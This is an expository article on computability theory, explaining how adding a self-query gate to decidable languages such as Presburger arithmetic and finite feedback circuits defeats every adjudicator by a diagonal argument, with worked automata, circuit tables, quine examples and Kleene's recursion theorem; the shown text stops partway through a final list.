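# Why a system that can query its own verdict cannot be judged correctly: self-reference, diagonal arguments and the limits of self-prediction

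## Programs, verdicts and languages in which every case can be decided

A formal language is decidable when an algorithm can answer every question of a given kind about its expressions. In July 2026 Platon Sifnaios, an independent researcher in Athens, proved that a decidable language can become undecidable through one small addition, a construct that lets a program read the verdict on itself. No function that gives every program in the extended language a definite verdict can be right about all of them, even if no computer could calculate the function.

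The proof is a diagonal argument, which rules out every candidate by building an object that differs from what each one assigns to it. Georg Cantor used such an argument in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Alan Turing used one in 1936 to show that no algorithm can predict, for every computing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Turing's theorem concerns languages that can express any computation. Sifnaios starts instead with languages so limited that an algorithm can decide every case in them, and asks how small an addition makes correct verdicts impossible. The question bears on anything whose behaviour may depend on a forecast of that behaviour, including an agent that tries to predict its own decision.

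### The basic terms

Here, a program is any item of a formal language that one can run or evaluate. This includes computer code, but also sentences of arithmetic, which one can evaluate to true or false, and circuit diagrams together with a starting state. Each language comes with a fixed computable list of all its programs, and a program's index is its number on that list. One can easily make such a list for any written language by taking the texts of one symbol in alphabetical order, then the texts of two symbols, and so on, and leaving out those that break the grammar. Indices turn programs into numbers, which an algorithm can take as input.

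A verdict is about whether a program succeeds, meaning that it produces a designated output. That output might be "true" for a sentence of arithmetic, or the number 1 for a piece of computer code. Code that prints 0 and stops does not succeed, and neither does code that runs forever without printing anything.

An adjudicator is a function that takes a program's index and returns a verdict, either "pass" (the program succeeds) or "fail" (it does not). An adjudicator is total if it returns a verdict on every program of the language. A total adjudicator is correct if it returns "pass" on every program that succeeds and "fail" on all others. A language is decidable if some algorithm is a total and correct adjudicator for it.

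An adjudicator can easily have one of these properties without the other. One that fails every program with an even index and passes the rest is total, but nobody would expect it to be correct. An algorithm that runs each program and returns "pass" if the designated output appears never gives a wrong verdict, but it is not total, because it gives no verdict on a program that runs forever. For example, a program might search for positive whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³ and print 1 when it finds them. No such numbers exist (this is the smallest case of Fermat's Last Theorem), so the program does not succeed. Someone who only watches it run will never learn this, because at every moment they see only that the search has not finished yet.

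A correct adjudicator can exist even if no algorithm can compute it. Mathematically, an adjudicator is a function, a table that pairs each index with a verdict, and the table may be infinite and follow no rule that an algorithm could apply. If every program either succeeds or does not, regardless of what any adjudicator returns, then exactly one correct table exists. The problem is decidable if an algorithm can fill in that table. Turing's theorem shows that no algorithm can do so for ordinary computer code, even though the table exists.

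### Where the question came from

Sifnaios calls a program a "distinction" and success "manifestation". A program with the verdict "fail" is "annulled", and one with the verdict "pass" is "exempt". This vocabulary derives from George Spencer-Brown's 1969 book *Laws of Form*, whose "calculus of indications" builds logic from a single sign, the mark. In *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016), a later work in the same tradition, the mark stands for the act of making a distinction.

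In this calculus, one builds larger expressions by enclosing an expression in a mark or writing another expression beside it. In the logical reading, enclosure means "not" and two expressions side by side mean "or". These two operations can express every Boolean function, that is, every rule that turns some zeros and ones into a single zero or one. For instance, "A and B" is "not (not-A or not-B)". Late in the book, Spencer-Brown lets an expression re-enter itself, as in the equation x = not x, which neither 0 nor 1 solves. Francisco Varela and Louis Kauffman later read such equations as processes in time, so that x alternates endlessly between 0 and 1. In this reading, the calculus describes circuits with feedback.

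In a companion paper, *Weak essentially undecidable theories of hereditarily finite multisets* (2026), Sifnaios looked for the point at which Spencer-Brown's calculus becomes undecidable. If one ignores the order of side-by-side expressions but counts repetitions, the expressions are nested multisets, collections in which the same item may occur several times. Repetition without nesting amounts to the addition of whole numbers, which is decidable, and feedback among finitely many bits is decidable too. According to Sifnaios, undecidability arises with the relation that holds whenever one expression occurs inside another, at any depth. Axioms for multisets that include this relation are as strong, in a precise sense, as Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of addition and multiplication that no consistent set of further axioms can make decidable.

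The paper on verdicts makes decidable languages undecidable in another way. It adds only one construct, the self-query gate, which returns the adjudicator's verdict on the program that contains it. Diagonal arguments were already well understood, and William Lawvere had given many of them a common form in 1969. Such frameworks prove impossibility wherever their conditions hold, but they do not sort languages by whether they admit a total and correct adjudicator. Sifnaios presents that sorting as the paper's contribution, together with the single syntactic feature that separates the two groups. The word "single" needs qualification, because a language can also become undecidable without a gate, as arithmetic with addition does when multiplication is included. The theorem establishes that adding the gate is enough to make a decidable language undecidable.

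The paper uses two decidable languages, one of arithmetic and one of circuits. Both predate computer scientists' interest in verdicts, and a reader can follow the deciding algorithm for each by hand on small cases.

### Presburger arithmetic

Presburger arithmetic is the language of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Its sentences are built from variables that range over 0, 1, 2 and so on, the signs for addition, equality and order, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". The language can express fixed multiples, because 3x is shorthand for x + x + x, but not the product of two variables. *Three views on Presburger arithmetic* (Chistikov, 2026) gives the examples that the language can state that every number is even or odd, but not that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. It cannot state the second because it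 has no way to express that a number is prime.

Some interesting questions can be expressed in such a language. For example, coins worth 3 and 5 can make any whole amount above 7, which can be written as the sentence "for every n, either n ≤ 7, or there are x and y such that n = 3x + 5y." Here the sentence is the program, evaluating the sentence is running the program, and the program succeeds if the sentence is true.

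The language is named after Mojżesz Presburger, a student of the logician Alfred Tarski in Warsaw. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a general procedure to decide whether a given sentence of logic is valid. Tarski suggested that Presburger study a limited fragment of number theory, and Presburger published a decision procedure for it in 1929, based on work for his master's thesis. According to Haase's *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic*, Hilbert saw the result as a first step towards completing the larger programme, which failed within a few years. *On existential Büchi arithmetic in two coprime bases* (2026) recounts that Alonzo Church showed that adding multiplication makes Presburger's arithmetic undecidable.

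Presburger's method removes quantifiers one at a time until only a comparison of fixed numbers remains. For example, it replaces "there is a y such that x = y + y" with "2 divides x". In 1960, J. Richard Büchi found a different method that uses finite automata and is easier to follow. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states. It reads a string of symbols once from beginning to end, changes state at each symbol according to a fixed table, and accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting.

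An automaton needs only two states to check addition. The one Haase describes reads three binary numbers i, j and k, one digit of each per step, starting with the units digit. It accepts if i + j = k. The two states are "carry 0" and "carry 1", because the carry is all that has to be remembered between columns, just as when adding on paper.

| Carry before | Digits of i, j, k that the automaton allows | Carry after |
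|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0,0,0 or 0,1,1 or 1,0,1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,1,0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,0,0 or 0,1,0 or 1,1,1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0,0,1 | 0 |

The automaton starts with carry 0, accepts if it ends with carry 0, and rejects at once if it meets any other combination of digits. To check 3 + 1 = 4, it reads 3 as 1,1,0, reads 1 as 1,0,0 and reads 4 as 0,0,1, with the units first. The first column is 1,1,0, which sets the carry to 1. The second is 1,0,0, which keeps it at 1, and the third is 0,0,1, which returns it to 0, so the automaton accepts.

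Longer formulas come from operations on automata. For "and", one runs two automata side by side and accepts if both accept; for "or", one accepts if at least one does. For "not", one swaps the accepting and non-accepting states. For "there is a y", one deletes the digits of y from the input and lets the automaton guess them, so that it may now move from a given state to several others. Since y may have more digits than the other numbers, the automaton must also be free to continue for a while on zeros. One then replaces it with an automaton that does not guess, whose states are sets of old states, each set recording every state the old automaton could be in by now. "For every x" needs no operation of its own, because it means the same as "there is no x for which not".

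The sentence "for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1" means that every number is even or odd. *Automatic Theorem Proving in Walnut* (Mousavi, 2016) lists it as an example of a formula with no free variables that is always true. The automaton for x = y + y reads the digits of x and y in pairs. Adding a binary digit to itself gives 0 or 10, so in each column the digit of x must equal the carry from the column before, and the new carry equals the digit of y. The same automaton works for x = y + y + 1 if it starts with carry 1 instead of carry 0. An automaton for the two equations joined by "or" can therefore start with either carry.

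The next step handles "there is a y". Without the digits of y, the automaton can be in either state at the start, so its first set of possible states is {carry 0, carry 1}. Suppose the next digit of x is 0. This rules out carry 1, because the digit of x has to match the carry. Carry 0 remains possible, and since the missing digit of y could be 0 or 1, it leads to both carries again. If the next digit of x is 1, carry 0 is ruled out instead, and carry 1 leads to both carries. The set is therefore {carry 0, carry 1} after every digit, and it always contains the accepting state. The new automaton thus has a single state and accepts every x. The automaton for "not" accepts nothing, so no counterexample exists and the sentence is true.

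The false sentence "there is an x such that x + x = 7" takes less time to decide. In binary, 7 is 111. The automaton for doubling starts with carry 0, so the units digit of the result must be 0, but the units digit of 7 is 1. The automaton therefore rejects in the first column, whether the units digit of x is 0 or 1. No path leads from the start to acceptance, so the verdict is "fail".

In both examples the algorithm settled a question about infinitely many numbers by inspecting a finite diagram. Trying values one by one would never have confirmed the sentence about even and odd numbers. The same procedure works for any sentence of the language. Once the last quantifier is removed, no digits are left to read, and the sentence is true if and only if some path leads from the starting state to an accepting state. This adjudicator is total because the construction always ends, and it is correct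 because each operation preserves meaning.

It can be extremely slow. Haase cites a 1974 result by Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin that the time needed for the hardest sentences grows at least doubly exponentially with their length, roughly as 2 raised to a power that is itself exponential. The known methods take triply exponential time. Some of this time comes from the automaton construction. Removing the guessing from an automaton with k states can produce one with 2ᵏ states, and a sentence with many alternating quantifiers requires this step repeatedly. Sentences with few alternations take far less time.

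The automata method has turned out to be quite usable in practice. Mousavi's program Walnut applies it to a somewhat richer language, which can also express facts about certain infinite sequences of symbols. Every question in that language can be decided, but *Almost Golomb Sequences* (2026) points out that there is no useful general limit on the running time. The questions in that work took seconds. Another group used Walnut to resolve open problems from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences (*Using Walnut to solve problems from the OEIS*, 2025).

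### Finite feedback circuits

The language of circuits looks quite different and has a simpler algorithm. A finite feedback circuit has n bits of memory and one rule for each bit. The rule is a Boolean function that computes the bit's next value from the current values of all the bits, and all the bits change at the same time. Sifnaios calls these circuits "re-entry systems", after Spencer-Brown, and shows in the companion paper that they are the same as synchronous Boolean networks. Biologists use such networks to model gene activity, and the patterns a network settles into correspond to cell types, according to *Upper bound for the stability of Boolean networks* (2025). A program in this language is a set of rules and a starting state. One natural definition of success is that a chosen pattern of bits appears at some step.

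A circuit with two bits, x and y, can follow the rules x′ = not y and y′ = x, where the prime marks the next value. Starting from (0,0), it moves to (1,0), then (1,1), then (0,1), and then back to (0,0).

| Step | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

After four steps the circuit is back where it began. The next value of each bit depends only on the current state, so step 5 repeats step 1, step 6 repeats step 2, and so on forever. If success means reaching (1,1), this circuit succeeds at step 2. A circuit that swaps its two bits, with x′ = y and y′ = x, goes from (0,1) to (1,0) and back to (0,1), so two steps are enough to show that it will never reach (1,1). The verdict "fail" is as well founded here as "pass" was for the first circuit, even though it covers an endless future, whereas nobody could establish a "fail" by watching the search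 for cubes.

Every finite feedback circuit eventually repeats itself in this way. A circuit with n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for 2ⁿ steps, it passes through 2ⁿ + 1 states, including the starting state, so at least one state must appear twice. After the second appearance, the circuit must do what it did after the first. Its history therefore consists of a transient, the steps before it enters a cycle, and then the cycle itself, whose length is the period. The transient and period add up to at most 2ⁿ. The circuit in the table reaches this limit, with a transient of 0 and a period of 4. With the rules x′ = 1 and y′ = x, a circuit starting at (0,0) goes to (1,0), then to (1,1), and stays there, so the transient is 2 and the period is 1.

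These two numbers serve as a certificate, which lets someone else check the verdict without trusting the adjudicator or knowing how it was reached. Suppose an adjudicator fails a circuit and supplies a transient t and a period p. The checker runs the circuit for t + p steps, confirms that the states at steps t and t + p are the same, and looks for the designated pattern among the states up to that point. If the pattern is not there, it will never appear.

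The certificate is short, but checking it by running the circuit can take a long time. A circuit with 60 bits has more than 10¹⁸ states, and a machine performing a billion steps per second would need over 36 years to go through them all. Still, the number of steps has a finite limit, which one can calculate before the run begins. General computer code has no such limit, because it can keep using new memory and so may never return to an earlier state.

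Once the transient and the period are known, an algorithm can decide much more than whether one pattern appears. In the companion paper, Sifnaios proves that an algorithm can answer every question about a circuit's run that is expressible in a certain logic of steps and sets of steps. For example, it can decide whether every step where x is 1 is followed by a later step where y is 1, or whether two circuits produce exactly the same run. To prove this, Sifnaios writes the run as a finite list of exceptions followed by a repeating block, then applies a theorem that Büchi published in 1962.

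Feedback of this kind is a sort of self-reference, since a bit's next value may depend on its current one. With the single rule x′ = not x, the equation that had no solution becomes a circuit that alternates between 0 and 1, and an adjudicator handles it as easily as any other. The circuit feeds back only its present state, but a verdict is about its whole run, and no rule can take as input whether the run will ever reach the designated pattern. Sentences of Presburger arithmetic cannot refer to verdicts either. A sentence may contain the number 412, which may happen to be that sentence's own index, but there is no way in its vocabulary to use a number as the name of a sentence or to express that the sentence with that number is true.

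## The self-query gate and the diagonal argument

The self-query gate lets programs read the verdict on themselves, which neither of these languages can do. Sifnaios writes it as ASK, a single symbol that takes no input. In a sentence of arithmetic, ASK can count as true if the verdict is "pass" and false if it is "fail". In a circuit, it can be an extra bit that stays at 1 or 0 for the whole run.

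A verdict is supposed to depend on whether the program succeeds, but the program's success may now depend on the verdict. Building the language in the right order avoids this circularity.

We first add ASK to the grammar without giving it a meaning, so that "not ASK" is a permitted text. We then number all the texts of the enlarged language by length and alphabet, as before, which requires only their spelling. Suppose "not ASK" gets the index 14. Next, we choose an adjudicator, which can be any function from indices to verdicts, however bad. Only after this choice, we define ASK to return the adjudicator's verdict on n when it appears in the program with index n. In "not ASK", it returns the verdict on 14.

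No step relies on a later one, so every program has a definite meaning before we ask whether the adjudicator is correct. If we instead defined ASK as the *correct* verdict, we would need to know which programs succeed before knowing what they mean, and no value would satisfy the definition for "not ASK".

### The contrary program

Under this definition of ASK, "not ASK" succeeds exactly when the verdict on it is "fail". It is therefore a contrary program, and its text and index are the same for every adjudicator. There are three possible cases.

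| Verdict on "not ASK" | What the program does | Property that the adjudicator lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "fail" | succeeds | soundness |
| "pass" | does not succeed | exhaustiveness |
| none | does not succeed | totality |

An adjudicator is correct if it is both sound and exhaustive. It is sound if it never returns "fail" on a program that succeeds, and exhaustive if it returns "fail" on every program that does not succeed.

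If the adjudicator returns no verdict, ASK never receives a value and the program produces no output. The program does not succeed, so "fail" would describe it correctly. But if the adjudicator returned "fail", the program would succeed and the verdict would be false. An observer whose verdict the gate does not query can correctly say that the program fails, because saying so does not change what the program does.

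The same construction works for circuits. Take a single bit x that starts at 0 and follows the rule x′ = not ASK, and let success mean that x is 1 at some step. After the verdict "fail", x becomes 1 at the first step. After "pass", it stays at 0 forever. (Sifnaios codes "fail" as 1 and "pass" as 0, so in the paper's notation the symbol ASK alone does the work of "not ASK" here.)

The paper notes that part of this three-way result is trivial, because an adjudicator must return "fail", return "pass" or return nothing on any program. The result is substantive because the adjudicator has a defect in each case, and one program, chosen before anybody picks the adjudicator, is enough to expose it.

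The contrary program is closely related to the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Nobody can consistently call the liar sentence either true or false, but the contrary program has a definite outcome once the adjudicator returns a verdict, and that outcome differs from the one in the verdict.

Self-reference alone does not create a paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) illustrates this with the sentence "This sentence is true". Its counterpart here is a self-confirming program that consists of ASK alone. The program succeeds exactly when its verdict is "pass", so either verdict would be correct.

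In a decidable language with the gate added, every program belongs to one of four kinds, depending on what it does under each verdict.

| Example | Outcome if ASK is true | Outcome if ASK is false | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | succeeds | succeeds | "pass" |
| 0 = 1 | does not succeed | does not succeed | "fail" |
| ASK | succeeds | does not succeed | both |
| not ASK | does not succeed | succeeds | neither |

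Longer programs fall into the same four kinds. The sentence "every number is even, or ASK" is self-confirming, because its first half is false and so its truth depends only on the verdict. "Every number is even, or not ASK" is contrary. "Every number is even or odd, or ASK" is true under either verdict, so the gate makes no difference.

An algorithm can find out which kind a given sentence is by running the decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic twice, first with ASK replaced by a true statement such as 0 = 0 and then with ASK replaced by a false one. A computable adjudicator can then return the shared result if the two agree, "pass" if the sentence is self-confirming, and anything if it is contrary. This adjudicator is right about every sentence except the contrary ones, so the gate makes errors unavoidable only for those. There are infinitely many contrary sentences, since one can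 append "and 0 = 0" to "not ASK" repeatedly, but the algorithm can recognise each of them.

### What the proof requires of a language

The proof needs a language with a numbering and two constant programs, one that succeeds whatever the verdict, such as 0 = 0, and one that never succeeds, such as 0 = 1. The gate stands for one of these programs, depending on the verdict. The numbering determines which verdict ASK returns in a given text.

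The diagonal argument may not apply to a language that lacks one of the two kinds of constant program. Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff describe such a language in *Generalizations of Rice's Theorem, Applicable to Executable and Non-Executable Formalisms*. It has assignments and if-else choices but no loops, and every program in it halts. If success means halting, an adjudicator that always returns "pass" is total and correct. It would remain correct if a gate were added, because a program that reads its own verdict and then makes a choice still halts. The contrary program cannot exist in this language because it would have to run forever after reading "pass".

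Whether a language can contain correct verdicts on all its own sentences can depend on how those sentences are numbered. Salehi (2022), in *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, constructs a decidable language that does contain them. It is Presburger arithmetic plus a function that turns the number of a sentence into the number of its negation. The numbering starts from an ordinary way of coding texts as numbers, then gives each true sentence twice its old code and every other text twice its old code plus one. This numbering is computable because an algorithm can decide which sentences are true. A sentence is then true if and only if its number is even, and the language can express evenness.

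This does not produce the usual contradiction, which requires a sentence that is true exactly when its own number is odd. Sentences in Salehi's language can state that some number is odd, but under this numbering none is equivalent to the statement that its own number is odd. A language can therefore contain correct verdicts on its own sentences without contradiction, as long as no sentence can access the verdict on itself and reverse it.

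The trick would fail if a gate were added, because Salehi has to know whether a sentence is true before numbering it, but a sentence with ASK has no truth value until it has a number and the adjudicator has returned a verdict on that number. This is one reason the order of the definition matters.

Sifnaios also points out that the theorem concerns languages as presented, with their grammar and numbering, rather than bare sets of programs. The distinction matters because the gate adds no new behaviour, only a text whose behaviour depends on the verdict attached to its own number. Once the adjudicator has returned its verdict, "not ASK" behaves exactly like 0 = 0 or exactly like 0 = 1, both of which the language already had.

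A grammar can also rule out the contrary program. Suppose ASK may appear in sentences of arithmetic but never under a "not", and counts as true when the verdict is "pass". Changing the verdict from "fail" to "pass" then never makes a true sentence false. No sentence is therefore contrary, and an algorithm can be total and correct, although self-confirming sentences remain.

F-omega is a programming language whose type rules restrict how expressions can be combined and guarantee that every program terminates. In 2016 Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg wrote an interpreter for F-omega in F-omega itself, though many researchers had believed, because of a diagonal argument, that no language with this guarantee could contain its own interpreter. Their interpreter recovers any program from a coded representation of it, and the argument does not apply because the type rules reject the diagonal program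 that the argument relies on. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, then considered an interpreter that accepts every text, checks the types itself and returns an error value where they do not fit. This definition makes the diagonal program legitimate again, and they proved that F-omega cannot contain such an interpreter. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of "interpreter".

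### When the gate reads a fixed table

According to Theorem 4.7 of Sifnaios's paper, if the gate is added to a decidable language, every adjudicator for the enlarged language lacks at least one of totality, soundness and exhaustiveness at the contrary program, so none is both total and correct. It does not follow that the enlarged language is undecidable under the standard definition.

Take Presburger arithmetic with ASK, and let the gate read the adjudicator that returns "fail" on every even index and "pass" on every odd one. This is a terrible adjudicator, but it is total and computable. To decide whether a sentence of the enlarged language is true, an algorithm can go through these steps:

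1. Find the index of the sentence and look up the verdict on it.
2. Replace every ASK in the sentence with 0 = 0 if the verdict is "pass", or with 0 = 1 if it is "fail".
3. Decide the resulting sentence, which is ordinary Presburger arithmetic.

For "not ASK" with index 14, the verdict is "fail". The algorithm replaces ASK with 0 = 1, gets "not 0 = 1" and returns "pass", which is correct. It is also correct about every other sentence and always finishes, so the enlarged language is decidable.

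This does not conflict with the theorem, because the algorithm is correct for a language whose gate reads a different adjudicator, the even-odd table. The two give different verdicts on sentence 14. If the gate read the algorithm instead, ASK would have a different meaning, and the algorithm would be wrong about "Not ASK", giving it the verdict "pass" when it is false.

The same three steps work for any total, computable adjudicator and any decidable language in which one can replace the gate with a constant. With an incomputable table, the enlarged language can be undecidable in the standard sense because programs can use the gate to reveal table entries that no algorithm could compute, not because of self-reference itself.

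The substitution in step 2 works because ASK takes no variable, so each sentence receives only one bit from the table. A symbol that applies to variables is far more powerful. *The Universal Fragment of Presburger Arithmetic with Unary Uninterpreted Predicates is Undecidable* (2017) studies a predicate P(x) with no fixed meaning, so a sentence is valid only if it holds for every possible P. Adding one such predicate makes Presburger arithmetic undecidable. The values P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on can record the whole run of a simple computing machine, which a single bit cannot, and a sentence can state the rules that such a record must follow.

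There are close parallels in languages that have no gate. Huizing and colleagues add a non-terminating statement to their loop-free language, so some programs no longer halt. Their theorem implies that no program in this language can determine which of the language's programs halt. For any candidate, a new program can include the candidate's text, apply it to the new program's own input, and then do the opposite of the candidate's verdict. Yet halting in this language is easy to decide by replacing each non-terminating statement with an instruction to write "NO" and running the result, which always halts. The program that carries out this procedure belongs to a richer language with loops, so the theorem does not apply to it.

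Rosko (2025), in *The Solver's Paradox for SAT*, gives a version of the diagonal argument for Boolean formulas, with computer-checked proofs. The formulas belong to a small language in which an expression can read the bits of another expression's code. Given an expression S meant to evaluate the others, Rosko builds a second expression, six bits longer than S, that duplicates its input, applies S and reverses the result. S evaluates this second expression incorrectly when the expression's input is its own code. If S is an ordinary circuit, a truth table written outside the language gives the right answer. But writing that truth table as an expression of the language creates a new S, and there is a new expression that it evaluates incorrectly.

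Rosko also shows that the direction of the error can depend on the coding. A verifier that looks at only the first bit of its input misses a true claim under one coding and accepts a false claim under another. The even-odd table behaves similarly. It fails a true sentence if "not ASK" has index 14 and would pass a false one if a different alphabetical order gave it index 15, but some error occurs under every numbering.

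### Why more computing power does not help

None of the three cases in the proof depends on how the adjudicator reaches its verdicts. It could be an algorithm, an infinite table filled by coin tosses, or a person who knows every mathematical truth. If the adjudicator returns a definite verdict on "not ASK" and the gate passes that verdict on, the verdict is wrong. The base language need not be decidable either. Its decidability matters only for the contrast with the situation before the gate was added. Rosko likewise writes that the theorem on evaluators "needs no bound, no decidability and no property of quotation".

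Stoddart (2019), in *The Halting Paradox*, gives an example small enough to check by listing every possibility. Success here means halting, so each verdict is either "halts" or "loops". The language begins with two programs: Skip, which stops at once, and Loop, which runs forever. There are four ways to assign verdicts to them, and one is correct. Adding a program S that looks up its own verdict, runs Loop if the verdict is "halts", and stops otherwise brings the number of possible verdict tables to eight. Six of them are wrong about Skip or Loop. The other two differ only on S, and both are wrong about it. Anyone can compute each table by writing down three words, so a lack of computing power cannot be the obstacle.

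Stoddart, following the computer scientist Eric Hehner, goes much further and argues that Turing's halting problem has the same defect as the example. On this view, nobody can program a general halting test because its description contradicts itself, not because halting is uncomputable. *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing* (2016) argues for the same diagnosis, which it calls "inconsistency of specification".

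This is a minority view, and comparing it with the gate suggests where it goes wrong. The diagnosis fits Stoddart's three-program language well. S reads the official table, so changing the table changes what S does, and no table can be correct. Ordinary code has no official table to read. A programmer can copy a particular halting test into a program and make the program do the opposite of whatever the test returns. That test will then either be wrong about the program or never return an answer. But the code determines whether the program halts, and applying a different test from outside does not change this. The description of a halting test is therefore consistent, even though no algorithm can satisfy it.

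Huizing and colleagues answer Hehner with a related argument. A specification language, which can define functions without providing a way to compute them, may well be able to express whether an ordinary program halts. But if it has a few basic constructs, it cannot express any property that some of its own functions have and others lack. As with the gate, the obstacle appears when a language is used to judge its own functions, whether or not anyone can run the programs.

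### The three-way trade

Sifnaios describes the result as a trade-off among three things: a definite verdict, a correct verdict, and a judge at the level it judges. According to the paper, one can have any two but never all three. A verdict is definite if it is always "pass" or always "fail" for a given program. A judge is at the level it judges if the programs it judges can query it.

Programs can query the even-odd table that judges them, and its verdicts are definite but sometimes wrong. The algorithm that decides the language with the even-odd table gives definite and correct verdicts, but the programs it judges cannot query it. For general computer code, a correct judge must also be more powerful than any algorithm, by an amount that logicians call a Turing jump. Programs can query reflective oracles that judge them, but the verdicts are not always definite, because these oracles may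 answer at random in borderline cases. The definition of a correct answer is adjusted to allow for this.

The "never" holds only when the conditions of the proof are met. In the loop-free language, where every program halts, an adjudicator that always returns "pass" has all three properties, even if programs can query it. Sifnaios also warns against reading the theorem as a proof that no language can contain a gate to its own adjudicator. Such languages exist, as the even-odd table shows, but if one contains a contrary program, its adjudicator cannot always be both definite and right.

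Stoddart's article describes another way to give up definiteness, a halting test that covers three programs and checks where each request comes from. If a request about the contrary program comes from within that program, the test stops with the error message "Cannot terminate". If the request comes from anywhere else, the test returns "does not halt". Stoddart counts a run that ends in this error as one that does not terminate, so the answer given outside is true. However, the test is not an adjudicator in the sense used here, because its response depends on more than the program's index.

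### Gates for every algorithm

For undecidability in the standard sense, one needs a single language, with one fixed meaning, that defeats every algorithm. A gate to one computable table cannot provide this, but a language with a separate gate for every algorithm can. Let ASK<sub>a</sub> be the gate that returns the verdict of algorithm *a* on the program containing it, and let c<sub>a</sub> be the program "not ASK<sub>a</sub>". The derivation takes three lines:

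1. By the definition of the gate, c<sub>a</sub> succeeds if and only if *a* returns "fail" on c<sub>a</sub>.
2. If *a* is total and correct, it returns "fail" on c<sub>a</sub> if and only if c<sub>a</sub> does not succeed.
3. It would follow that c<sub>a</sub> succeeds if and only if it does not, so no algorithm is total and correct for this language.

A table shows why such an argument is called diagonal. Each row above the bottom one lists one algorithm's verdicts on the first few contrary programs. These verdicts are made up, but the bottom row follows from them.

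| | c<sub>1</sub> | c<sub>2</sub> | c<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | fail | pass | pass |
| Algorithm 2 | pass | pass | fail |
| Algorithm 3 | fail | fail | fail |
| Correct verdict | pass | fail | pass |

Program c<sub>1</sub> reverses the verdict of algorithm 1, c<sub>2</sub> reverses that of algorithm 2, and so on down the diagonal from the top left. The bottom row therefore differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and from every later algorithm's row in at least one column, so no algorithm produces it. The row still exists, because here the meaning of each program does not depend on which algorithm judges it.

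Ding and Zhang give the classical form of this argument for functions on whole numbers. Suppose a computable function u could take the code of any total computable function and an input, and always return that function's value on that input. Then p(x) = u(x, x) + 1 would also be total and computable, so it would have a code. Applied to its own code, p would have to return a number one greater than itself. The "+ 1" has the same role as "not" in the contrary program.

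Their theorem also shows how much must be added to a language to obtain undecidability this way. No computable list contains all the algorithms that always return a verdict and no others. If one did, reversing the n-th algorithm's verdict on n, for every n, would give an algorithm that always returns a verdict but is not on the list. Since a language needs a computable list of its programs, it can include gates for all of these algorithms only if it also includes gates for some that never answer on certain inputs. Some of its programs will then run forever, which cannot happen with sentences of Presburger arithmetic. The gates therefore add all of general computation to a simple language, and with it the undecidability that Turing had already found.

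In the abstract of his paper, Sifnaios makes the stronger claim that a single gate "destroys decidability uniformly". "Uniformly" is accurate, since one text, fixed in advance, defeats every adjudicator that the gate might read. But each adjudicator gives ASK a different meaning and so produces a different language. In each language the adjudicator behind the gate is wrong somewhere, although if it is total and computable, another algorithm still decides the language. The claim is therefore right if "decidable" means that the adjudicator that programs can query is itself total and correct. In the standard sense of "decidable", the claim holds only for a language that can express a gate to every computable verdict function.

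Ordinary programming languages come close to this without any special symbol, because a program can run any algorithm as a subroutine. To build a contrary program in one of them, a programmer only needs a way for the program to obtain its own index, and the recursion theorem provides one.

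## How ordinary programs refer to themselves without a gate

At first it seems that no program could contain its own complete text. If it held the text in quotation marks, it would have to be longer than itself. But a program can store part of its text and compute the rest from that part. Even an instruction in English can do this:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

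Anyone who carries out this instruction ends up writing the instruction itself. A two-line program in the language Python works the same way:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template in `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap, `\n` is a line break and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The expression `s % s` fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks. The program prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above.

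Once a program has rebuilt its text, it can do other things with it. The next program asks for a verdict on it:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nif judge(me) == "fail": print(1)'
me = s % s
if judge(me) == "fail": print(1)
```

After the second line, `me` holds the complete text of the program. The name `judge` stands for any adjudicator written in Python. It takes a text instead of an index, but one can compute either from the other. A full version would also have to include the code of `judge` in both the program and the template. If success means printing 1, the program succeeds exactly when `judge` gives it the verdict "fail", so it is a contrary program that Python can express without a gate.

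### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs can refer to themselves in every general-purpose language. According to his second recursion theorem, for every computable function f(y, x) there is a program with index e that returns f(e, x) on any input x. A programmer can therefore write a program as if its index were already available to it.

The proof relies on a function S that only edits text. S(p, y) takes a program p with two inputs and returns the index of a program with one input, which runs p with its first input fixed at y. *On the Semantics of Intensionality* gives the construction in this form, which takes three steps (*On the Semantics of Intensionality* (2016) also dates the theorem to Kleene's 1938 work):

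1. Let d be the index of a program that returns f(S(y, y), x) on inputs y and x.
2. Let e = S(d, d).
3. On input x, program e does what program d does on inputs d and x. It returns f(S(d, d), x), which is f(e, x).

The expression S(d, d) has the same role as `s % s` in the Python programs, where a template fills its own gap.

Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* uses a second form of the theorem. Let h be any total computable function from program indices to program indices. Then some program n behaves exactly like program h(n), although their texts may differ. To get this from the first form, let f(y, x) be the result of running program h(y) on x.

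For instance, h might turn each program into one that runs it and adds 1 to the result. The theorem then gives a program whose result must equal its own result plus 1. No number equals itself plus 1, so the program must run forever. A general-purpose language avoids a contradiction here only because its programs are allowed not to halt.

### An error for every algorithm

Sifnaios (2026), in *The gate of self-address*, turns this into a procedure for finding an adjudicator's mistakes. Theorem 3.1 of the paper provides a total computable function d. Given the index a of any algorithm that someone proposes as an adjudicator, d(a) is the index of a program that does the following:

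- It runs algorithm a on the index d(a).
- If a returns "fail", it outputs 1.
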